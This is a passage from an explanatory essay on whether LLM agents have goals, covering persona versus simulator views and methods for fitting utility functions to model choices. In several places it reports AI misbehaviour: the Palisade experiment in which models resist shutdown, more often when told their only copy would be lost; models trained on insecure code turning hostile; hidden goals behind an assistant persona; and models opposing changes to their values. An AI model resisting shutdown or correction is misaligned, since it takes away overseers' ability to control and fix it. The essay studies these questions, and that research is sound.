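| Consequentialism | It judges plans by their outcomes. | It stops donating if the hospital wastes the money. |
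| Scale | Its choices respond to distant and long-term effects. | It saves this year in order to give more next year. |
| Coherence | It works as a whole towards the plan it judged best. | One session doesn't undo the work of another. |
| Flexibility | It adapts its plans when circumstances change. | It finds another way to pay when the page is down. |

Coherence here means unity of effort, which is different from having consistent preferences. An agent could put all its effort into one plan and still violate the Independence axiom.

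Existing agents do better on some criteria than on others. The Bau Lab's agents showed flexibility when they repaired their own browser. The small agent that Nachkov and colleagues tested showed little coherence, because it kept proposing a task it had already finished.

The criteria are more useful for deciding which predictions to trust than for giving a yes or no answer, because they set no threshold for having goals. An agent that is flexible but thinks only on a small scale will probably get around a broken payment page, but it can't be counted on to save for next year.

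### What the goal belongs to

Even if the example agent meets one of these standards, it isn't obvious which part of it has the goal. It could be the model's weights (the numbers set during training), one running instance of the model, the persona, or the whole scaffold with its memory.

Whether an LLM agent has goals matters to anyone who wants to influence it. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that blames Anna for everything Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Similarly, a threat or an offer to an AI agent will work only if it affects whatever has the goal.

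A specific goal, such as helping one hospital, is hard to attribute to the weights, because thousands of agents with different identity files can run on the same weights, and some of those agents may work against each other. It is also hard to attribute to the hardware, because a provider may process one conversation on several servers and many conversations on one chip.

Of the candidates earlier philosophers proposed, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of the hardware. As the model processes a conversation, it stores internal results for each word or part of a word and uses them to produce later words. These results can contain information that the transcript doesn't. In the carrot example, the plan to end on "rabbit" existed before the word appeared in the text.

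But an instance is too short-lived to explain a freebooter's long-term goals. If each heartbeat starts a new session, an instance might last only a few minutes. An agent that funds research for a year has to include the files that connect its sessions.

Arbel and colleagues define an agent by the goals it acts on, so one agent can include memory files, several models or a swarm of copies. Similarly, a company can follow one strategy for decades while all its staff change.

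Copying makes this harder to apply. Suppose someone copies the example agent's files to another server and gives the copy its own money. If the goal is for the hospital to get funding, a donation by either one achieves it for both, and we might as well treat them as one agent. But if each one's goal is to make the donation itself, they are rivals.

An agent's behaviour might show what it counts as itself. Beckmann and Butlin mention a proposal by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Christopher Register to count AI individuals by what they care about when they care about their own welfare, if they do. Arbel and colleagues cite a relevant experiment in which Palisade Research tested whether models would resist being shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when Palisade told them in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a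 shutdown.

Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But the added sentence also makes the situation more like a story about an AI fighting for its life, and a model playing a part in such a story would also resist more.

### Changing the model and keeping the files

Suppose the provider of the example agent's model withdraws it, and the scaffold switches to another company's model. The agent keeps its money, its SOUL.md and all its memory files. Whether it keeps its goal depends on what the goal belonged to.

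| What has the goal | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| The weights | It goes with the old model. |
| One running instance | It had already ended with the last session. |
| The persona | It survives if the new model takes on the same character. |
| The scaffold with its memory | It survives if the new model acts on the files much as the old one did. |

Beckmann and Butlin argue that switching models mid-conversation produces a new mind. The new model can't use the old one's stored results, so it has to read the transcript and build its own. If the switch came two words into the line about the rabbit, the new model might end the line with "habit" instead. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees and counts the whole sequence as one individual, a "thread", because each model takes over the conversation from the one before.

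An agent that starts every session by rereading its files loses less when its model is replaced, since its stored results would have disappeared anyway. Its preferences can still change, because two models may respond differently to the same text. Suppose SOUL.md ranks donations above research and research above computing. A new model that follows the file will keep that ranking. But the file doesn't record that the agent was indifferent between research and a 60% chance of a donation. The 60% came from how the old model weighed the two, and the new model might put it at 80%. The utility of research, u(R), would then rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and the agent would choose research over a 70% chance of a donation that it used to accept.

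To predict an LLM agent's behaviour, it makes most sense to treat the scaffold and the particular model in it as a unit. Anyone who has fitted a utility function to the agent should refit it when the model changes, even if the agent keeps its name and describes its aims in the same words.

### Whether the model is only playing a character

A more basic objection is that none of this is about goals, because a language model only continues text. Its training text is full of people who want things, so it has learned to write as such people would. "Simulators", a 2022 post by a writer known as janus, described a language model as an engine that can produce a vast range of characters. Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a similar view in 2023, treating a model's behaviour as role-play. On this view, SOUL.md describes a character, and the model predicts what that character would do next. With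 another file, it could play a miser just as well. The model does not share the character's goals, just as an actor playing Hamlet does not want revenge.

The comparison with the theatre fails when the character can act on the world. An actor playing a murderer doesn't kill anyone, but a model that plays a philanthropist with a real bank account pays a real hospital. If the model stays in the role and deals with obstacles as a philanthropist would, the role has the same effects as a goal, which is enough for it to count as a goal by Dennett's standard.

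The objection is still useful because the role might end. An actor stops playing Hamlet if the theatre catches fire, and a long conversation or an unusual prompt might similarly make a model stop playing the philanthropist. Predictions based on the philanthropist's goals would then fail.

How likely that is depends partly on how firmly the character is established in the model. Beckmann and Butlin review evidence that some characters are more stable than the simulator view suggests. When researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it also began to express hostility to humans and recommend violence. Other researchers traced this change to directions in the model's activations, and could bring out or suppress the malicious character by adding or subtracting those directions.

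Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and recorded each model's average activations in each role. Although the activations have thousands of dimensions, 70% of the variation between roles lay in a space of 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model. The main dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the usual AI assistant, to roles like ghost and demon.

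In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to claim to be conscious. They left the text unchanged and edited only the stored results from the model's own turns, to make them more like those of an ordinary assistant. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the edit, and a language model every time with it. Since the text was the same, the character must have depended partly on the model's internal state, which a freebooter loses when a session ends.

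Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas, which shape a model's behaviour broadly, from roles, which a model can play without changing much else. An assistant playing Voldemort as a role still refuses harmful requests, but if researchers push a model to adopt the character more deeply, it no longer refuses them. Suppose the example agent's SOUL.md describes a ruthless fundraiser, but the agent refuses to lie to a donor. The fundraiser is then probably a role played by the assistant that the AI company trained, so the file alone is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

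### Whether anything lies behind the persona

In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on an Anthropic research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on the simulator view to explain how AI assistants behave. On their account, a model first learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the finished system does. They consider it reasonable to attribute goals to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel, even if it is doubtful whether the model itself has any.

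It is unclear whether all of a system's goals belong to the Assistant, the character the LLM is trained to play. On one extreme view, the LLM is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On the other, it has its own goals and is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which the system pursues a goal that none of its characters has. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character kept the current user talking. Reading such an agent's SOUL.md or observing any single session would not reveal that goal.

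One of their experiments tests whether preferences appear outside the Assistant's own speech. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to toss a coin and assign a simple probability problem if it landed heads, or the task of planning to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the model systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, whereas the same model before its assistant training was typically close to even.

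The result is hard to reconcile with the trained model being a neutral predictor. But it doesn't show that a shoggoth exists, because the Assistant's preferences may also influence other text that the model writes. Marks and colleagues also found that, without the usual chat formatting, a request for a poem about cats led Claude Opus 4.6 to write formatting data for a computer notebook. An agent with hidden goals could have used that opportunity to pursue them.

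Gilg and colleagues give more direct evidence that preferences depend on the persona. They prompted Gemma to adopt an evil persona, whose preferences correlated weakly and negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). The probe they had trained on the Assistant still predicted the evil persona's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. Its scores were higher for harmless tasks under the Assistant and for harmful tasks under the evil persona. Steering the model along the probe's vector also changed the choices of all six personas they tested. The model seems to use some of the same mechanisms for different personas' preferences, but they found no clear underlying set of preferences that all the personas shared.

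A correlation of 0.24 is weak, however, and the vector might measure how well a task fits the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because they could also use the vector to make the model choose tasks that went against its prompt.

### Evidence that would separate the views

An observer could test whether the example agent has a goal by creating an obstacle that its files don't mention. If SOUL.md explains what to do when a payment page is broken, the agent can get around the problem just by following those instructions. If it overcomes many different obstacles without instructions, habit becomes a poor explanation of its behaviour.

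To find out how much the persona matters, the observer could replace the whole of SOUL.md rather than change a phrase in it. If the agent's preferences change to match the new file, they belonged to the old character. If a preference persists under every new file, including files that directly oppose it, it probably comes from training, but it could still belong either to the Assistant or to something behind the Assistant. The best evidence for a shoggoth would be a stable preference that none of the model's characters had and that kept appearing in text outside the Assistant's voice, as in the coin test.

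Realists would also want to find an internal state that represents the goal, alter it, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. That requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give to customers who use their models over the internet. If a freebooter runs on an open model, researchers could try the experiment on their own copy. If it rents a closed model, outsiders have to rely on its files and behaviour.

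## Choosing the outcomes the utility function covers

To infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour alone, an observer must first decide which outcomes the agent was choosing between. A payment of $500 to a hospital on 3 March could count as a donation, a donation on an odd-numbered day, a donation to that particular hospital, or a transfer through a particular web page. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which links consistent preferences to utility functions, assumes a fixed list of outcomes and gives no method for choosing it.

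### An agent that alternates

Suppose that every morning for 30 days the example agent has the same choice, at the same price, between a donation (H) and computing (C). It donates on odd days and buys computing on even days.

No utility function over H and C makes both choices strictly best. The choices on odd days are strictly best only if u(H) > u(C), and those on even days only if u(C) > u(H). If u(H) = u(C), everything the agent did was optimal, but 30 donations in a row would have been optimal too.

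An observer can make the utility function fit again by adding the date to each outcome, as with the earlier agent that took research on Monday and a gamble on Tuesday. That gives 60 outcomes, with a utility of 1 for each one the agent chose and 0 for each one it turned down. But day 31 has two new outcomes that no earlier choice involved, so the function could assign them any utilities. The observer may well expect a donation because 31 is odd, but that expectation comes from the pattern of past choices, not from the utilities.

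With two options a day, there are 2³⁰ possible 30-day records, or about a billion. Utility functions over H and C without ties can fit only two of them, all donations or all computing. If outcomes are dated, each record fits some utility function, so no record could have counted against the claim that the agent was maximising one.

Other lists of outcomes fit the record and still make a prediction.

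| What counts as an outcome | Fits the 30 days? | Prediction for day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Donation or computing | No | None |
| Donation or computing on a particular date | Yes | None |
| Donation or computing on an odd or even day | Yes | Donation |
| Total donations and total computing so far | Yes | Donation |

The last row assumes that the agent prefers the number of its donations to equal the number of its computing purchases or exceed it by one. Someone could test this against the row above by giving the agent a free block of computing on the morning of day 31. An agent that cares about totals should then donate on both day 31 and day 32 to catch up. An agent that cares about odd and even days should go back to buying computing on day 32.

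### Why any behaviour maximises something

Dated outcomes are one case of a general result. Suppose first that nothing happens by chance. Let h* be the agent's complete history, meaning everything it observes and does from start to finish, and define

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 for every other history h.

The agent's behaviour produces h* with certainty, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a utility above 1, so no other behaviour could do better. The proof requires no assumptions about the agent, so it also applies to a falling stone.

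The utility function needs only a small change to handle chance. A payment page may or may not work, so the same agent can end up with different histories. Its policy specifies what it would do after any sequence of events. The utility function can therefore assign 1 to every history in which all the agent's actions follow the policy, and 0 to all others. The agent then ends up with a history with utility 1 however the chance events turn out. If the agent itself acts at random, the function can assign 1 to every history made up of actions it might have taken. Its behaviour is still optimal, although any other mixture of those actions would be too.

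The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a version of this construction in a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. His version awards a point for each action that matches the policy. That works if the agent runs forever. But if the policy is to spend the last of the money and shut down, the agent could collect more points by staying on instead. The version above avoids this by assigning zero utility to any history that deviates from the policy.

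### What consistent preferences leave open

Shah was responding to a common argument that a very intelligent AI agent will have consistent preferences, because others could otherwise exploit it. On this argument, people should therefore model the agent as an expected-utility maximiser and expect it to pursue some goal, perhaps a dangerous one. Shah objected to the last step. A robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks an action beginning with the letter A each maximise a utility function over histories, but neither has a goal in the ordinary sense.

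Making the robot intelligent would not change this, because it could have an excellent model of the world and never use it to decide what to do. Shah agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but that depends on the people who build robots, not on the theorem.

The construction fails if utilities can depend only on snapshots of the world that contain no record of what the agent did. But snapshots leave out things an agent might care about. For example, a bank balance doesn't show whether the agent earned the money honestly. Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would be about snapshots.

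In a review posted under the essay, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, accepted the mathematics but thought Shah had attacked the wrong claim. Kosoy read Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Shah was answering, as arguing only that an agent already assumed to be goal-directed must be an expected-utility maximiser. Shah replied that readers came away believing the stronger claim, whether or not anyone had meant to make it.

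Their disagreement is mostly about who said what. Kosoy also wrote that even the weaker claim is empty without some limit on the utility functions. If the example agent gets around every broken payment page, that is good evidence it has a goal, but an observer still has to work out whether the goal concerns this hospital, patients in general or the agent's reputation as a donor.

### Fixing the outcomes in advance

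The simplest remedy is to list the outcomes before looking at the choices, and to leave out the agent's actions. The list might include the hospital receiving $500, but not which buttons the agent pressed.

There is always more than one reasonable list of outcomes for the utility function to cover. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a mouse running towards a piece of cheese in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). The mouse may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat now or later. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score only measures how well a particular formal model fits the system.

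That seems right, but it matters less to someone who only wants predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a replacement piece of cheese, and an experimenter could test this. An observer could also tell the example agent about a second hospital that treats twice as many patients for the same money. The agent should switch if it cares about patients and stay if it cares about the first hospital. There will always be some finer distinction that nobody has tested, so a utility model's predictions are limited by the distinctions it includes.

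### Penalising complicated utility functions

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah by asking when it is a good idea to model something as an expected-utility maximiser. He answered that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected-utility maximiser. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and then looked for the action with the best consequences would be much longer and no more accurate.

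By this standard, the alternating agent as described so far doesn't have a goal. The rule "Donate on odd days, otherwise buy computing" takes one line, and restating it as a utility function only makes it longer. The answer could change if the agent also worked around broken pages, price rises and closed accounts, because a list of separate rules for these would soon be longer than a statement of its goal.

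The length of a program depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A more practical difficulty is that no general method finds the shortest program, so an observer can only compare the programs somebody has thought of. Shah, commenting on the post, objected that the test also depends on what the observer knows. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

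### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared explanations of behaviour that involve a goal with explanations that don't. They moved a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and calculated how well each kind of explanation predicted its path. A "device" picks each move based on what is in front of it and its last move. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route. Both can make mistakes. Orseau and colleagues gave the two kinds equal probability initially, then updated with Bayes' rule.

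The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability that each explanation gave to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

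The gap of 6.9 for the direct route gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a goal. The slow route also counts as goal-directed, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have got there at all. Both explanations fit the random path badly, yet the device explanation still gets a probability of 92%, because the method only compares the two explanations and both may be poor.

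The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. In another test, the triangle moved towards one balloon, then turned towards another. Lower scores are better, and the device scored 64.5, compared with 92.1 for an agent that had to keep a single goal and 30.3 for one that could switch. An observer who assumed that goals never change would have concluded that the triangle had no goal.

The alternating agent could be following a rule based on the calendar, or it could have the goal of keeping donations and computing level. Both explanations fit all 30 days, and 30 more ordinary days would not change the odds between them. The free block of computing is far more informative. If each explanation predicts 95% of choices correctly, the agent's choice on day 32 shifts the odds by a factor of 19.

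### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's idea that a goal is whatever helps predict behaviour. Entropy here measures how random a choice is. In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time.

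1. Choose something that the mouse can affect and a utility function over it. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible. This gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it picks the better side more and more reliably.

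3. Find the β that best predicts what the mouse does. Going to the cheese 80% of the time requires e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

4. Take the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the figure for random guessing. The first is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 and the second is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always turned left would find the cheese half the time and score 0, but if the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 0.69. MEG therefore can't distinguish a goal from a habit unless reaching the same outcome sometimes requires different actions, as it does when the hospital's payment page is down.

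The alternating agent's score depends heavily on which outcomes are listed. If the utility depends only on whether the hospital receives money that day, the best β and the score are both 0. With dated outcomes, the same 30 days score 0.69 per choice. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the outcomes are an agent's own actions and any utility function is allowed, any agent that doesn't act at random gets the maximum score. Scoring a language model with its own text as the outcomes would therefore tell us little. For an LLM agent, the outcomes should be things that happen after the text is written, such as money arriving in the hospital's account.

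Easy goals also provide weak evidence. In one experiment, a perfect player's score fell as the target grew from one square to four, because more ways of moving would have reached it. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, whether the result is good or bad.

MEG is hard to use on a freebooter. It requires running other behaviours in the same environment to see what they would have achieved, so payment records are not enough. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the formal model has only one decision-maker. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A freebooter that trades with other agents would constantly face this problem.

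### Scoring an agent without naming its goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid choosing a utility function. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so they asked how likely a policy is to result from picking a reward at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it. They divided this by the chance of picking the same policy at random. A high ratio means the policy is good for many rewards. In a stricter version, only a few states or moves carry reward, which favours policies that plan far ahead.

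Nobody can calculate these chances directly for a large system, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to predict how a policy had been produced. If both ways of producing a policy are equally common and the classifier assigns an 80% probability that a policy came from a reward, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They tested this on 10,000 small random decision problems with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that scored as goal-directed tended to keep moving and to pass through states with more options.

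They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on maths problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word) of each text, and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier could distinguish these versions by their activations, even on a second set of problems. But learning from one random token is only loosely similar to pursuing a distant reward, so this experiment is a weak test of whether a language model has goals.

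### Tests on language models

Low scores on these measures can also come from lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has. It estimates those abilities from subtasks, then checks how fully the model uses them on a larger task that needs information gathering, effort and planning. If the example agent overpaid for computing, an observer could test whether it can compare two prices. If it can, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the overpayment.

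In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through mazes to a goal square assigned in the prompt. The model chose optimal moves less often in mazes that were bigger or had more walls. Arghal and colleagues then rotated and reflected the mazes and swapped the start with the goal, which changed the correct moves but not the difficulty. None of these changes significantly affected its performance, so a habit such as preferring to go right can't explain the results.

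They also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one past a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

A utility function that covers only the goal square would predict most of the model's moves but not its detours to collect keys. Adding "has the key" to the outcomes would improve the fit, although the model may not value keys at all. It may collect them because keys in stories and games usually open something, and because the prompt explained what they were for. One test would be to replace the key with an object that has no such associations and see if the model still goes out of its way to collect it.

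Some of the wasted moves may also have been reasonable given what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues used probes on the model's activations to recover a rough map of where it took itself and the goal to be, and its moves broadly matched that map. A donation sent to a scammer by mistake could also be reasonable given what the agent believed, so a record of the agent's choices should include what it had been told as well as where the money went.

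### Writing down a model that could fail

Before recording the agent's choices, the observer should write down a list of outcomes that will recur, a rival explanation of the agent's behaviour that doesn't assume a goal, and at least one choice that this explanation and expected-utility maximisation would predict differently.

For the example agent, the list could be the original three outcomes: a donation (H), research (R) and computing (C). This list omits dates and payment methods, so the observer is assuming that they don't matter. The rival explanation is that the agent repeats its last payment whenever it can. To test this, the observer could wait until the agent has bought computing when nothing else was on offer, and then offer it a choice between H and C. The utility model predicts that the agent will donate, while the rival explanation predicts that it will buy computing again.

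If the agent keeps buying computing, the utility model has failed. The observer can then look for a distinction missing from the list of outcomes, such as whether the day is odd or even, but should test the revised list on new choices, because the observer used the old ones to revise it.

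## Collecting choices and fitting a utility function

Once the observer has a list of outcomes, they need to find out how strongly the agent prefers each one to the others. The quickest way is to ask the agent. Its answers give elicited preferences, which may differ from those it shows when it spends its money.

### Asking for choices

1. Write each outcome as a short, concrete sentence, such as "The hospital receives $500 this month".
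2. Show the agent two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask it to reply with one letter.
3. Ask again with the two outcomes swapped.
4. Repeat both versions, starting a new session each time.
5. For each pair, work out the choice rate, which is the share of answers that favour a given outcome.
6. Fit a utility scale to most of the pairs, and use it to predict the rest.

Repeating a question helps only if the answer can vary. At temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the observer learns which outcome it favours but not how strongly. Several later studies follow the method of *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which asked most of its questions ten times at temperature 1.

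If an agent runs on a scaffold, each session should load the agent's SOUL.md and memory files. The observer should restore the memory files to their original state after each session, or the agent may write down its first answer and repeat it in later sessions.

### Fitting a scale

A common way to turn choice rates into utilities goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. In a Thurstonian model, the utility of an outcome varies from one trial to the next. Each time the agent considers outcome i, its utility is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean μᵢ − μⱼ and variance σᵢ² + σⱼ². The agent picks i whenever this difference is positive, so

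P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose each variance is ½, so that the square root of their sum is 1. The example agent picks a donation (H) over research (R) in 84% of trials, and research over computing (C) in 69%. Since Φ(1.0) = 0.84 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69, the utility of a donation is 1.0 higher than that of research, which is 0.5 higher than that of computing. If we set the utility of computing to 0, research has a utility of 0.5 and a donation 1.5. The model then predicts that the agent will pick H over C with probability Φ(1.5), or 93%.

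The observer didn't use that third pair in the fit, so it can test the fitted utility function. With 100 answers for each of the first two pairs, sampling error could put the prediction anywhere from about 87% to 97%. An observed rate of 60% would be far outside that range.

If the agent chose H over C in 60% of trials, its ranking would still be H, then R, then C, but the strengths of its preferences would not fit a single scale. If all three variances are equal, a single scale requires H to beat C at least as often as it beats R, which means in at least 84% of trials. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Allowing the variances to differ lowers the minimum only to 69%, so no choice of variances would make a single scale fit a rate of 60%. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) test language models for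 strong stochastic transitivity and suggest that a model that fails the test may be switching between several rankings.

With a longer list of outcomes, the observer can hold back many pairs. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, held back 5% of the pairs in each of four sets of outcomes, such as policies or numbers of animals saved. Across seven models, the fitted utilities predicted the favoured outcome in an average of 94.4% of those pairs. This measure doesn't account for the strength of a preference. The example agent's scale would pass even with the 60% result, because it correctly predicted that H would beat C more often than not. The observer should therefore also compare the predicted and observed rates.

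### How consistent the answers were

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all, so the researchers started with a random selection, fitted initial utilities, and then concentrated on pairs with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

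More capable models (measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam) gave more consistent answers. A model answering at random would have cyclic preferences among three outcomes, breaking Transitivity, a quarter of the time. The largest models had them less than 1% of the time. The fitted scale also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. Probes could recover the utilities from the activations of larger models almost as accurately as a direct fit to their choices.

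Later papers dispute how much of this consistency comes from the models themselves, but random answering can't explain it. Some of it is easy to produce, since any model that has learned that people like presents and fear disasters will rank a kayak above an asteroid strike. Such rankings don't help much in predicting whether an agent will fund a hospital or a research project.

### Gambles and open questions

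A model can have a utility scale for guaranteed outcomes without being an expected-utility maximiser. Mazeika and colleagues therefore included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and measured their utilities in the same way as those of other outcomes. For an expected-utility maximiser, a lottery's measured utility should equal the expected utility calculated from its prizes. The average difference between the two shrank as models became more capable. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

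The example agent would do badly on this test. Its choice rates put research a third of the way from computing to a donation (0.5 out of 1.5), but it was indifferent between research and a 60% chance of a donation, which puts research at 0.6 of the way. The first scale depends on how reliably the agent chooses and the second on the risks it accepts. An observer who used the first scale to predict gambles would expect the agent to prefer an even chance of a donation or computing, worth 0.75, to research, worth 0.5, but the agent prefers research. An observer who wants to predict an agent's choices between gambles should therefore ask it about gambles. Failing this test doesn't prove that an agent's preferences are inconsistent, because the example agent could still satisfy all four axioms.

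Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some situations as a means to others. In each of 20 small scenarios, two starting situations led to a good or bad result with different probabilities. More capable models gave the starting situations utilities that fitted those probabilities better. The fit was poor when the probabilities were unrealistic, for instance when hard work made a promotion less likely.

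Finally, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the fitted utilities had some predictive value outside the A-or-B format.

### The values found and the attempt to change them

The most widely applicable part of the analysis is a method for calculating exchange rates between goods. For N units of a good, such as lives saved in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a·ln N + b, then found the quantities at which two goods had equal utility. GPT-4o's choices suggested exchange rates of about ten American lives for one Japanese life and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

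These ratios are sensitive to small errors in the fitted utilities. If two curves have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a, so a rate of ten to one corresponds to a utility difference of 2.3a. An error half that size would multiply or divide the rate by about three. A model's ranking of two groups is therefore more reliable than the exact number of lives.

More capable models had more similar utilities, perhaps because their training data overlapped. Most models had similar, left-leaning political preferences. More capable models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, but also more opposed to having their values changed. Their opposition to such changes would matter to anyone hoping to correct a freebooter, although the models only compared descriptions of the changes and had no chance to resist one.

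Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly to change a model's utilities. They used US census data to write profiles of citizens, had a large Llama model answer each question as six of them, and trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the share of votes for each outcome. The smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell. The test questions drew on the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, so much of that gain may be on new pairings of outcomes the model had already seen. After training, the model named its highest-utility option on 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6%. The link between its utilities and its free choices was already weak before training, and most of it remained.

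### Reading utilities from token probabilities

Asking a question many times estimates a probability that the model has already calculated. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The probability of each token is proportional to e^(u/τ), where u is the score and τ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this rule is identical to a standard economic model of human choice, with the scores as utilities. For a model that has to answer A or B,

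ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (u_A − u_B) / τ

so a single run of an open model is enough to measure the gap. At temperature 1, the example agent's 84% for H over R gives a gap of 1.66, and its 69% for R over C gives 0.80. The total of 2.46 predicts that it will pick H over C 92% of the time, almost the same as the Thurstonian model's 93%.

The formula holds for any prompt, including one that asks for the capital of France, so it isn't evidence that a model has preferences. The relevant test is whether the scores stay consistent from one question to the next. Buchanan and Foster ran this test by offering twelve models pairs of investment portfolios with different average returns and risks. For closed models whose scores they couldn't see, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

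Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one worse on both counts, and preference cycles were rare for most models. But adding a third portfolio worse than both others often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, although in the economic model an irrelevant option should make no difference.

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function, V = μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the average return, σ is its standard deviation (both in per cent) and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has an average return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an average return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The fitted functions predict that Qwen 3 (8B), at the low end of the range, will choose the riskier portfolio and that Ministral 3,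 at the high end, will choose the safer one.

To check the method, they trained a Llama model towards two chosen values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new portfolios, the fit gave 0.000087 and 0.00456. The method can therefore recover a utility function that was trained into a model, at least for choices as simple as these.

A freebooter usually reasons before it acts, but these scores describe an immediate answer. When Buchanan and Foster let four models explain their reasoning first, all four estimates of β changed, and Llama's fell from 0.009 to 0.005. An observer should let the agent reason as much as it normally would, even though this means collecting repeated answers again.

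### What can corrupt the answers

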